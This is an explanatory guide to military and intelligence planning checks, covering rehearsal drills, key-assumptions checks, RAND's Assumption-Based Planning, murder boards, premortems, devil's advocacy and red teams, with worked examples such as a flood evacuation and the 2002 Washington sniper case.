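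The drill often turns into a briefing. In early fiscal year 1999, the trainers reported that a battalion-sized force's combined arms rehearsal was often just a talk by the commander or the operations officer. The signs are that people sit down and read from notes, and staff officers take turns saying "no change". In March 2026, trainers on *The Crucible*, a podcast from the Joint Readiness Training Center, another Army training center, were still warning against "dog and pony shows". They wanted leaders who could make decisions at the model and units that acted at the same time, as in the minefield example, because conflicts otherwise go unnoticed.

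In other drills, the staff redesigns the plan. The National Training Center's trainers saw units use rehearsals to make up for a wargame they had skipped or rushed, which led to a string of changes to a plan that nobody had checked. In the 2019 vignette, the executive officer left the movement to the objective out of the wargame to save time because he thought the rehearsal would catch anything the staff had missed. Warning signs include a recorder who can't keep up, or two commanders leaving with different versions of the plan. Birch and Kirby would send a plan that needs major changes back to planning, which is sound advice if there is time. If the attack is four hours away, the commander may have to accept a hurried change or a known fault, either of which is much worse than spending an hour on wargaming the day before.

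Supply and medical units are often missing from rehearsals. In 1998, brigades at the National Training Center routinely rehearsed supply separately from combat, and combat commanders rarely came to the supply rehearsal. Ambulance crews often drove their routes for the first time under fire, without working radios and with nothing marked on their maps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) describes a similar habit among division and corps staffs, who planned the fighting and assumed that the supply and protection planners would adapt to the finished plan.

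If a drill reaches the end state and nobody has mentioned fuel or a wounded soldier, the supply and medical units were absent or silent. Barnes and colleagues want supply events to come up at the point in the drill when they would happen, since a summary at the end does little for coordination. *Rehearsal Scripts* allows a separate supply rehearsal, but it should start right after the main one, while most of the participants are still there, and go through the same branches of the plan.

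Drills also tend to make the enemy too easy to beat. In many rehearsals at the National Training Center, the whole company got through the minefield without casualties and then destroyed every enemy at the objective. The 1993 guide may encourage this a little, since it has the intelligence officer play the enemy's most likely course of action. *Needs Emphasis Trends* recommends a first run in which everyone succeeds, so that they learn the plan, and a second with casualties and a different enemy plan. Birch and Kirby suggest including parts of the enemy's most dangerous course of action. After the drill, the group can ask which units took losses and what the enemy did that the commander disliked. If nobody can answer, the drill tested little more than the plan's timing.

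Many units don't rehearse at all. The Joint Readiness Training Center's trainers say that rehearsals are often the first thing units cut when time is short. At the 2025 exercise, Neal saw units that treated them as optional "punished for it almost immediately". He also blames his own regiment's slowed movement and loss of combat power on weak rehearsal of how to bypass an obstacle and poor breaching drill.

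### Does a good rehearsal predict a good battle?

Barnes and colleagues report that trainers could predict a unit's performance "somewhat reliably" from how it rehearsed, especially when the rehearsal was close to battlefield conditions. *Needs Emphasis Trends* later said that good rehearsals usually come before successful operations, and trainers at the Joint Readiness Training Center have since said that successful units held disciplined rehearsals of artillery support.

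These trainers' impression deserves some weight because they have watched many units, but they give no figures. They also saw the rehearsal before they judged the battle, so those who saw a bad one may have looked harder for mistakes afterward.

Even if the correlation between good rehearsal and winning is real, good units may simply rehearse well and fight well. Imagine 100 battalions, half with experienced leaders and half without. Forty of the experienced battalions rehearse well, as do 10 of the inexperienced ones. Suppose also that rehearsal has no effect, and that experienced battalions win 80 percent of their battles and inexperienced ones 20 percent. If each battalion fights one battle, 34 of the 50 that rehearsed well should win (32 experienced and two inexperienced), against 16 of the 50 that rehearsed badly. A trainer who saw success rates of 68 and 32 percent might well conclude,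 wrongly, that rehearsal caused the difference.

In the Army Research Institute study *Light Infantry Performance at the Combat Training Centers*, Dyer, Fober and colleagues (1992) looked for factors at a battalion's home base that correlated with trainers' ratings of its platoons and companies. Platoons got higher ratings when they had better-qualified soldiers, when their leaders had more experience and had served together longer, and when they had done more small-unit and night training. The study covered six battalions but had complete data on only two, and unexpected deployments ended the project before the researchers could repeat it with a larger sample. None of the study's eight groups of background measures covered how a unit rehearsed before a battle, so it can't confirm or refute the trainers' claim. But a platoon whose leaders have worked together for a year would probably rehearse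 better too, which makes the imaginary battalions fairly plausible.

Neal's account also doesn't separate the effect of rehearsal from other causes. The units that kept their strength at the 2025 exercise had rehearsed their movements, but they were also good at camouflage and at spreading out their vehicles. The 11th Armored Cavalry never skips a rehearsal, but it is also the National Training Center's resident enemy force and fights on the same ground many times a year, so it would be hard to beat even if it rehearsed less.

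Barnes and colleagues also observed that the actions a unit practiced carefully generally worked in battle, while the ones it passed over quickly often led to its defeat. This is better evidence because it compares parts of one unit's plan, so differences in leadership between units can't explain the difference in results. It still isn't conclusive, because leaders may skip the parts they haven't worked out, and those parts might fail even after an hour at the model.

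A fairer test would take units about to fight the same mission at a training center, randomly assign half of them an extra two hours for a ROC drill, and have trainers who did not see the drills rate the battles. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much a drill improves a unit's chances. A commander can still use the correlation as a warning. If the leaders can't say at the model where they will be at 0630, either the plan is flawed or they don't fully understand it, and they still have time to find out which before the attack starts.

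## How to run a key-assumptions check

A key-assumptions check is meant to find wrong forecasts that everyone planning an operation has accepted. Leaders rehearsing at a terrain model can discover that their timings conflict, but they will not notice a wrong forecast they all share. The check takes an analyst or a small group an hour or two. It is most useful at the start of a project, before anyone has grown attached to an answer, and is worth repeating just before a judgment or plan becomes final.

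### The four steps

The CIA's tradecraft primer, a manual of step-by-step methods called structured analytic techniques, divides the check into four steps. The US Army teaches the same four in the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Teaming Handbook*, a guide for officers who challenge other people's plans:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
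3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises the judgment cannot do without, and note what conditions or information would undermine each one.

When they state their judgment in the first step, people who have worked on a problem for weeks may find that they don't agree on what it is. "The ceasefire will probably hold" could mean until spring or until next year's election, and the longer forecast depends on more assumptions.

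The second step is the hardest, because people rarely notice the premises they are surest of. Georgetown University suggests separating what a scenario states from what the reader has added. In its example, a lawyer enters a house of worship and speaks to a spiritual leader. Most people will picture an age, a sex and a religion, although the sentence mentions none of them. An analyst can check each paragraph of a draft in the same way.

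*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report for the Army by the research institute RAND, recommends finding a plan's assumptions by looking for the choices in it. If an army says it will stress offensive operations, its planners must believe something about the world that makes attacking better than defending, and that belief is an assumption. A promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality reveals much less, since no army would choose the opposite.

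For the third step, the primer gives seven questions:

- How confident is the group that the premise is correct?
- What explains that confidence?
- What circumstances or information might undermine it?
- Is the premise really an uncertainty that the group has been treating as settled?
- Could it have been true in the past but be less true now?
- If it is wrong, would the judgment change significantly, and how?
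- Has the discussion turned up new factors that need study?

Asking how confident the group is in an assumption is more useful when the group also asks where the evidence came from. Three reports that agree may all rely on one source, and would then justify little more confidence than a single report.

The question about the past matters because people can keep repeating a premise after it has gone out of date. For decades, the US Army's plans assumed that it would have large forces stationed in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this could have stopped being true: an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the troops to leave, or American voters could have demanded their return. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared, which few planners would have picked as the most likely cause. A group that had asked only whether the premise was true would have answered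 yes until shortly before it failed.

### Sorting the premises and inviting outsiders

The next step is to sort the premises by how well the evidence supports them. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, uses three groups: supported, uncertain and unsupported. Treating the middle group as "supported with caveats" helps because someone then has to write the caveat down.

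In the evacuation of the flooded town, trucks have to carry 400 people across a bridge. The premise that the bridge can bear a loaded truck is supported if engineers inspected it this morning. If they inspected it last month, before the river rose, the premise is supported with caveats, because nobody has looked at the foundations since. If the only evidence is that somebody remembers seeing trucks on the bridge, the premise is unsupported. Analysts should then either look for evidence or tell the reader that their judgment depends on something they don't know.

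The wiki also advises inviting outsiders. People who have worked together on a subject tend to share assumptions about it, and these may go unquestioned. A colleague from another office doesn't know which questions the team considers settled, so they may ask one.

But outsiders can't run the whole check. Dewar and colleagues found that listing an organization's assumptions required detailed knowledge of it. They thought people from elsewhere were almost better for the next task, thinking of events that could make those assumptions fail. It therefore makes sense for the team to draft the list and for a mixed group to challenge it.

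If the most senior person speaks first, the others may only add to that person's list of assumptions. A method from the Army's handbook works well here. Everyone writes a list in silence, and then a facilitator goes around the room taking one item from each person, without comment, until the lists run out. The leader should not announce a preference beforehand.

### The Washington sniper

The primer's worked example is the October 2002 shootings around Washington, in which a sniper killed people apparently at random. The initial working assumption was that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The primer breaks this profile into five premises and assesses each one. *Key Assumptions Check*, a set of online notes on the technique, summarizes the assessments and reports who the sniper turned out to be.

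| Premise | Assessment | What proved true |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | True |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | False; he had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out others carries some risk | False; he was Black |
| He has military training | Possible, but not enough to exclude people without it | True; he was an Army veteran |
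| He is driving a white van | A credible witness said so, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans | False; he drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

The police would have risked little by assuming the sniper was male, since nearly all such killers have been men. Past cases also suggested that he was white, but less strongly. That might justify looking at white suspects first, but not ignoring everyone else. The assumption that he had military training was weaker still, because people can learn to shoot well without joining the army.

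The assumption that the killer drove a white van deserved the most scrutiny. If the witness was right, the police still had more than 70,000 vehicles to check, so the assumption narrowed the search only slightly. If the witness was wrong, officers looking for white vans would let the killer drive past. Because the possible harm was much greater than the possible benefit, the police had good reason not to rely on the assumption, even if the evidence for it was fairly good.

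The CIA wrote this example years after the police had caught the killers, so it knew which premises to list and which to doubt. Investigators at the time could have listed dozens of others, such as that the killer lived nearby or would keep using the same rifle. The ratings are also less accurate than they first appear, because "male" and "acting alone" get the same one, though the first was true and the second false. A group that followed the table would have stopped excluding blue cars, which might have helped a great deal, but it would still have expected one man in the car. The example illustrates the method well, but it is very weak evidence that the method would have caught the killers sooner.

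### Five premises at 90 percent

The sniper profile was correct only if all five premises were true. Suppose the police had been 90 percent sure of each, which is generous given the assessments above. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others no more or less likely, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. People who feel confident about every part of an argument are often surprised by how little confidence they should have in all of it together.

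The 59 percent figure assumes that the premises are independent. If they aren't, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. In 100 such cases, each premise would be false in ten. If no two premises are ever false in the same case, 50 cases contain a false premise and all five hold in the other 50. If the premises are always false together, only ten cases contain a false premise and all five hold in the other 90.

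Premises in real plans often fail together because they have a common cause. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners assumed that certain Iraqi institutions and infrastructure would still be working when the troops arrived, whether or not the regime survived. Lieutenant General Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps, later said that they all stopped working at the same time when the regime collapsed. A planner who treated these premises as independent would have underestimated the chance that they would all hold. The planner would also have prepared for separate failures, such as a city without police or a city without electricity, when the troops faced both at once.

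A group can allow for dependence between premises by estimating their probabilities in order. It asks how likely the first is, then how likely the second is if the first is true, then how likely the third is if both are true, and so on. Multiplying these figures gives the probability that all the premises are true, whether or not they are independent, provided the estimates are good.

Even a correct figure of 59 percent is the probability that all the premises are true, and the conclusion may have a different one. Suppose the conclusion is that the police will catch the killer within a month. A correct profile would help, but they could also catch him through a fingerprint or a telephone tip. Say they have a 90 percent chance if the profile is right and a 60 percent chance if any part of it is wrong. Their overall chance is then

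0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.6 ≈ 0.78,

or 78 percent. In the real case, the police did catch the killers, although three of the five premises were false.

If no other route leads to the conclusion, its probability is at most 59 percent. For example, a plan that fails whenever any of its five premises fails has at most a 59 percent chance of success, and its chance may be lower because plans also fail for reasons nobody listed.

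Multiplying the probabilities of premises is easy to abuse. A critic who dislikes a forecast can split its five premises into ten, assign 90 percent to each, and conclude that the forecast has a 35 percent chance of being right. But splitting the premises doesn't make the forecast any less likely. If the critic splits one premise into two parts that must both be true, each part has to be at least as likely as the original premise, and is usually more likely.

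### What planners do differently

Analysts can publish a judgment that leaves a question open, as long as they tell the reader, but staff officers have to fill the gap with an assumption to write the order. Joint doctrine therefore lets planners make an assumption only if they need it, and requires them to confirm or disprove it as soon as they can.

To apply doctrine's test of necessity, a staff can cross out an assumption and see whether planning can continue. In the flood plan, the staff can't schedule a second lift without assuming when the river will reach the road, so that assumption is necessary. The staff might also assume that the rain will stop by evening, but should drop that assumption because no part of the plan depends on it. The realism test rules out assuming that the enemy lacks a capability it has, or that friendly forces have one they are unlikely to get.

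Crossing out assumptions could save joint planning groups some of the hours they lose arguing about them. In an imagined scene from the Small Wars Journal primer, one group argues so long that it misses its briefing with the operations director.

Once an assumption is in the plan, the staff has to confirm or disprove it as quickly as possible. They work out what information would settle the question and ask whoever is likely to have it. If the commander needs the answer for a major decision, the question goes on the list of "critical information requirements", the things the commander most needs to know. Ideally, the staff settles every assumption before issuing the order. If a key assumption is still open by then, the staff needs a branch plan to follow in case it proves false.

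A telephone call to the forecasters would probably have settled the assumption in the flood plan. Other assumptions can't be settled in advance. A staff planning for a crisis years ahead may not learn whether a neighboring country will open its airfields until the crisis begins, so it has to write a branch plan in case they stay closed.

Doctrine lets subordinate headquarters treat the assumptions they inherit from a higher headquarters as true unless there is proof to the contrary, but they should challenge any that seem unrealistic. Without a rule like this, every battalion would have to redo its brigade's work. The drawback is that a false assumption can pass through several headquarters, and each staff may suppose that another has checked it.

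A commander's intent can contain unstated assumptions. In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general, gives the example of a force that has to evacuate American citizens from a foreign country and secure the embassy. This intent assumes that the evacuees can reach the collection points, and it doesn't specify whether soldiers should fetch them if they can't. The plan may also need contracted civilian aircraft, which might be available in a calm country but not in a hostile one. Marshall would have the staff state each of these assumptions and decide what to do if it is false.

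### RAND's Assumption-Based Planning

Dewar and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a full planning method, Assumption-Based Planning. They developed it for Army planners who were looking as far as thirty years ahead and had mostly extrapolated from current trends. The end of the Cold War had just shown that trends are a poor guide when the world changes quickly. Planners using the method start from an existing plan and look for changes in the world that could make the plan fail.

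The planners begin by listing the assumptions that underlie the plan and picking out the important ones, which Dewar and colleagues define as those that would force a significant change in the plan if they were false. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the better term "load-bearing". An assumption can matter a great deal in other ways without being load-bearing. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but it would operate in much the same way if it had to fight alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the plan was in serious trouble if they weren't.

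The planners then ask which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make it false within the period the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues warn repeatedly that people drift from considering what could happen to considering what they think will happen, and then prepare only for that.

To prevent this in the Army study, the researchers asked sixteen RAND colleagues, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after sleeping for thirty years. The participants had to guess what the Army's missions had become, but first they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed what they thought might have changed, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman or whether most weapons still fired projectiles. The researchers matched the questions to the assumptions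 they threatened.

The method then offers three kinds of response:

- A signpost is an event or threshold, chosen in advance, that shows an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
- A shaping action is something the organization does to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if failure would be welcome.
- A hedging action prepares the organization for the assumption's failure.

In the flood plan, the signpost is the upstream river gauge. A shaping action would be to ask the dam operator to hold back water until the evening. A hedging action would be to borrow buses and park them in the town, which helps only if the water comes early. To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a world in which the assumption has already failed and asking what the organization would do there. This makes people plan seriously for an event they might otherwise dismiss as unlikely.

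A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. The river gauge is close to ideal because it gives a number and no enemy controls it. Political signposts are usually worse. The Army assumed that it would continue to play a leading role in keeping global stability, and the United Nations taking over as peacekeeper would be a sign against that assumption. But a single UN intervention wouldn't prove that the UN had taken over, and Dewar and colleagues doubted that even interventions in three of the next four conflicts would.

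They describe a more successful political signpost at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a huge platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Western European countries informally limited the Soviet share of their gas market to 35 percent, and Shell's planners worried that the limit would end if relations improved. So they identified people who might lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

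The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who worked on Shell's scenarios, and he gives few details of what the company did when the signs appeared. The story shows that a political signpost can be specific, but readers can learn little from it about how many of Shell's other signposts never appeared or how much money the warning saved.

### Ranking the premises

A staff that finds thirty load-bearing assumptions can't investigate them all by the next morning. Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, which they define roughly as importance multiplied by the chance of failure. The example below uses invented figures for four assumptions in the flood plan. It measures an assumption's importance by how many people would still be in the town when the water covers the road if that assumption failed.

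| Premise | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river stays off the road until the second lift crosses at 1600 | 20% | 200 people | 40 |
| All ten trucks keep running | 30% | 40 people | 12 |
| The bridge can bear loaded trucks | 2% | 400 people | 8 |
| The shelter has enough beds | 50% | None | 0 |

The premise about the river ranks first by a wide margin, so the staff should call the forecasters before counting the beds. The premise about the bridge ranks third, although its failure would do the most harm. The premise about the beds is the most likely to fail, but it ranks last because sleeping on a floor is only uncomfortable.

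The ranking needs some judgment, because the order in which to investigate assumptions depends partly on how much time and effort each investigation takes. An engineer might inspect the bridge in half an hour, and if it fails nobody gets out by truck, so skipping the inspection because the bridge scored 8 would be foolish.

The percentages are also a problem. The staff could base the river's 20 percent on how often past forecasts were more than two hours out, but it may have no such record for the other premises. Marshall uses colors instead, from green for a likely assumption to red for an improbable one, with black for "uncertain". The black rating is useful because a staff that has no idea whether the bridge will hold should look for information, while one that has good evidence of a 50 percent risk may already have all the information it can get and needs a branch.

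Marshall also rates how sensitive the plan is to small changes. The river could arrive an hour and fifty minutes earlier than forecast without harming anyone, but if it arrived another twenty minutes earlier, 200 people would be stranded. When a plan depends on a threshold like this, the staff should ask how close their estimate is to the threshold, as well as how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

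### Trivial, vague and invisible premises

Some groups write down everything they take for granted, including that the roads will still exist and that soldiers will need sleep. Each item is true, but a long list makes the one premise that matters hard to find. Dewar and colleagues set no maximum number of assumptions, but consider 2,000 clearly too many. General Anthony Zinni, a retired Marine who vigorously challenged his planners' assumptions, complained that "many are pointless and some assume away problems." Marshall recommends asking "So what?" of each assumption. If the plan would be the same without it, the group can delete it.

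Software can make long lists even easier to produce. In 2025 Scott Roberts had GPT-4, an older language model, extract the assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers. It found about thirty, of varying quality. His program gave the model the report in pieces, so it often missed evidence elsewhere in the document. Newer models can read a whole report at once, which should reduce that error, but somebody still has to decide which of the thirty assumptions, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

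Other premises are too vague to be proved wrong. Marshall lists the belief that Iraqis would welcome the invading force among the untested assumptions of the Iraq war. That wording is hard to test, because a cheering crowd supports it and an ambush can be blamed on a few extremists. A version that is easier to test would be "Convoys in the city will face fewer than five attacks a week by the end of the second month," because two officers who disagree about the war could agree on whether it had turned out to be true.

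A precise premise can also depend on several unstated ones. The Army's handbook gives the example that a brigade will be available to a commander in thirty days, which can't be tested directly until day thirty. The premise depends on how long the brigade needs to prepare and load, the weather at the airfields, and whether the enemy disrupts the ports. Once the staff has listed these separately, it can check the loading time without waiting for day thirty.

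The most dangerous assumptions may be the ones planners don't know they are making. According to RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises can often be traced to an assumption that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. In their Army study, Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They printed a sample of nine, and arguably only the implicit ones in that sample were important by their own definition. This is one study of one plan, but the result isn't surprising, since someone who writes an assumption down has at least thought about it.

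Some premises go unnoticed because they look like facts. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks. The exact number makes it seem as if somebody counted the tanks, but it is an estimate from indirect evidence. An analyst who goes down the list and questions only the items that look like assumptions would miss it.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help people spot their assumptions, as MacEachin warned in his foreword to Heuer's book. According to Dewar and colleagues, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity with little relevance to their profession. The usual remedy is to bring in outsiders, but they should be people who don't share the group's assumptions, and a visitor from the next office may well share them. The sixteen people who imagined sleeping for thirty years all worked at RAND, a limitation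 the researchers there acknowledged.

### When nobody follows up

A group can do all of this well and still gain nothing if it files the list and carries on with the plan regardless. Marshall thinks the wording of joint doctrine encourages this. The doctrine directs staffs to resolve their assumptions before issuing the order, which could suggest that the work ends there. But an unresolved assumption becomes more dangerous once troops are acting on it.

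NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 shows how long an assumption can go unrevised. Throughout the planning and up to the eve of the campaign, allied leaders widely assumed that President Slobodan Milosevic would give in after a modest set of air strikes. The bombing went on for weeks, and then months, before they recognized that the assumption was false.

The Army's handbook recommends "validation points", set times when the staff reviews its list of assumptions. The staff removes those that have become facts or proved false, and for each false one it must ask whether the plan is still feasible or needs a new branch. Marshall would also number the assumptions and put the numbers in the table that shows which decisions the commander will face and when. An officer preparing for a decision could then see at once which assumptions it depends on.

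Neither measure works unless somebody is responsible for it. The river forecast entry on the flood plan's list should therefore include the noon gauge reading and name the officer who takes it.

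## Murder boards, premortems and red teams: having others attack the plan

A planning staff that checks its own plan may miss the assumptions its members share. It can bring in outsiders, as a murder board or a red team, to attack the plan. It can also tell one of its members to argue against the plan, or hold a premortem, in which the planners suppose the plan has already failed and write down why.

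### Running a murder board

There seems to be no standard published procedure for a murder board. The version below is a reasonable design for a battalion's plan. It draws partly on *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), in which the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined why groups that challenge plans succeed or fail.

Five or six members are enough. For the evacuation of the flooded town, they might be an engineer, a transport officer and a supply officer from other units, somebody who knows the river, and a chair whom the planners can't overrule. None of them should have worked on the plan. The advisers warned that many talented people lack the temperament for this work. They also said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they had served on such groups. The commander should write one, such as "Find out what could leave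 people in the town when the water reaches the road."

The day before the board meets, each member reads the order, the synchronization matrix, the list of assumptions and the minutes of earlier meetings, which may contain objections that nobody followed up. Members send their questions to the chair, who removes duplicates and gives each member a subject, such as the river, the bridge or the trucks. Otherwise the board may spend the whole hour on whatever the first speaker raised.

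The person responsible for each part of the plan answers questions about it without help. If the operations officer answers for the transport officer, the board can't tell whether the transport officer understands the plan. "I don't know" has to be an acceptable answer, since people who can't say it will guess. As in a key-assumptions check, the commander should hold back their own view until the end.

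A recorder writes down every point, and the board doesn't break up until each one has an outcome. Only the commander can accept a risk, and the plan's authors can't close a point against themselves. The evening before the flood evacuation, part of the record might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Outcome | Who acts, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan need a second lift? | There are only ten trucks | Look for buses | Supply officer, 2200 |
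| What happened to the liaison officer's report about the dam? | Nobody knows | Call the forecasters | Intelligence officer, 2000 |
| What if a truck stalls on the bridge? | A recovery vehicle will wait at the far end | Answered | Nobody |
| What if the shelter runs out of beds? | People will sleep on the floor | Commander accepts the risk | Nobody |

### Preparing a presenter or stopping a plan

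Some murder boards prepare speakers. Hans Mark, a physicist who directed NASA's Ames Research Center in California from 1969 to 1977, set up a standing group of critics to question anyone who proposed a new project. According to NASA's *Atmosphere of Freedom* (2014), a history of the center, he wanted to toughen people up for their presentations at headquarters. Ames was shrinking, and he thought it needed programs that its staff could defend against any attack. American officials also use murder boards to prepare Supreme Court nominees for their Senate hearings.

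Other boards can stop a plan, which gives the presenter a reason to hide its weakest part. The presenter has good reason to show that part to a preparatory board, because the board will help to fix it. However, the presenter may also learn a smooth answer to a sound objection there and get a bad plan approved. Members and presenters should know beforehand which kind of board they are attending.

The origin of the name is obscure, though it is usually traced to the Pentagon. Some people credit Mark with the invention, but NASA's history says only that he created the board at Ames. Transblawg's *Up before the murder board* (2005), a post on a legal translation blog, reports the columnist William Safire's discovery that a Massachusetts newspaper used "murder board" in 1916 to translate the German name for a police homicide squad. This earlier use is probably a coincidence.

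There is also little evidence for military boards with the power to stop a plan. The same post quotes a line, apparently from the Guardian, about a Pentagon "murder board" of senior combat officers who kill any important mission that lacks adequate planning. The post cites no regulation and gives no example of a mission that a board stopped.

The record is better for intelligence, where the practice had another name. Until the early 1970s, the Board of National Estimates reviewed the most important American intelligence papers, and its job was to question the whole draft. According to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (2023), one or more members in effect argued the opposing case.

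### The premortem

Planners can run a premortem without outsiders. Psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem* describes the procedure. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The group collects these one at a time, as it would when listing assumptions, and the planners then look for ways to strengthen the plan.

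In the flood battalion, the leader might say, "It's seven o'clock tomorrow evening. The road is under water and 200 people are still in the town. Why?" Someone would probably write that the river rose early. The liaison officer who reported the dam two days ago could raise it again, this time at the leader's request.

Klein gives an example from a project to develop software for the military. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would not fit easily on the laptops people used in the field, so it could take hours to run.

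The main experiment behind the technique is older. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events, separately varying whether the event was past or future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for certain events, and more of those reasons were specific incidents. When certainty was held constant, whether the event was past or future made little difference. This suggests that the leader should state as fact that the plan failed, rather than ask "What might go wrong?"

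Klein's article cites this study for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. That overstates the finding, because the researchers counted and classified explanations of hypothetical events and had no correct answers to score them against.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for handling an H1N1 flu epidemic and had them assess it by a premortem or another method, such as listing its pros and cons. Confidence in the plan fell most after the premortem. Lower confidence is welcome if planners start out overconfident, as they often do, but a technique that lowered confidence in good and bad plans alike would give the same result. One of the three researchers had also invented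 the premortem. It would be more useful to know whether planners write better plans after holding one.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a plan on assignment. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. She describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

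In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose the victim's compensation from eight bands, from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone initially favored less than $150,000. Each participant then read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to the other three. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

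Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. The dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments every time. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she was arguing, so she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue it. Even so, only sincere dissent led people to propose more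 solutions. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, whether her own view was unknown, opposed to the role or the same as it.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part. When a colleague sincerely thinks the plan will fail, the others have to wonder why a sensible person believes that, and whether they have missed something. When the colleague is playing a part, the others can skip that question and look for rebuttals. They also can't persuade the colleague, who isn't expressing an opinion. By the end they have practiced defending the plan and may feel that it has survived a test. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that an appointed critic also has little to gain by pressing hard, so the criticism may be weak.

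The experiments suggest that sincere dissent works better than a devil's advocate, but they don't show that devil's advocates make things worse. Nemeth's article gives the direction of the differences but not their size, and the first experiment measured thoughts, not confidence. That experiment mainly compared assigned with sincere dissent, so a devil's advocate might still be no worse than having no dissent, as the second experiment suggests. German researchers who studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three also found that real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing a one-sided search for information.

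A scripted dissenter also can't discover new facts, but a devil's advocate reviewing the flood plan could phone the dam operator and report that the gates are open. That would give everyone new information, and her sincerity would hardly matter. An appointed critic is probably most useful when looking for facts that others can check. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, provides a little evidence for this. In the study, 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those whose critic also had to offer a counterproposal, though they took longer to plan.

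American intelligence managers raised some of the same doubts decades earlier. After the surprise Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to consensus judgments. His staff interviewed senior officials, most of whom opposed a permanent devil's advocate. They said that deadlines were too tight and that role-players drift toward extreme positions. They also worried that policymakers wouldn't know what to do with a contrary assessment that the analysts themselves didn't believe. The staff noticed that managers preferred the options least likely to have any effect.

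In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed, as a compromise, appointing a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. The rule was still sensible, particularly for papers on which everyone agrees, because there may be no sincere dissenter to ask.

### Choosing among the alternatives

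A standing red team is a group whose regular job is to challenge its own organization's plans. The US Navy has run one since the early 1970s to look for ways an enemy could find and attack its missile submarines. The Defense Science Board attributed the team's long life to steady funding, very competent people, access to the details of the submarine program, and direct access to a senior official outside that program who could order changes.

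The times in this table are rough estimates for a battalion or brigade plan.

| | Premortem | Assigned devil's advocate | Standing red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks the plan | The planners | One member of the group | Outsiders with training |
| Cost | Under an hour | Several hours of one person's time, and a longer discussion | Permanent salaries, and days of work on each plan |
| When time is short | Best choice | Possible if the advocate already knows the plan | Only if the team already exists and has followed the planning |
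| When rank inhibits speech | Good, especially if the lists are unsigned | Protects one person | Good if the team reports directly to the commander |
| When the authors hold all the expertise | Good, because it uses what they know | Good if the advocate is one of them | Weak, unless the authors share their data and explain it |

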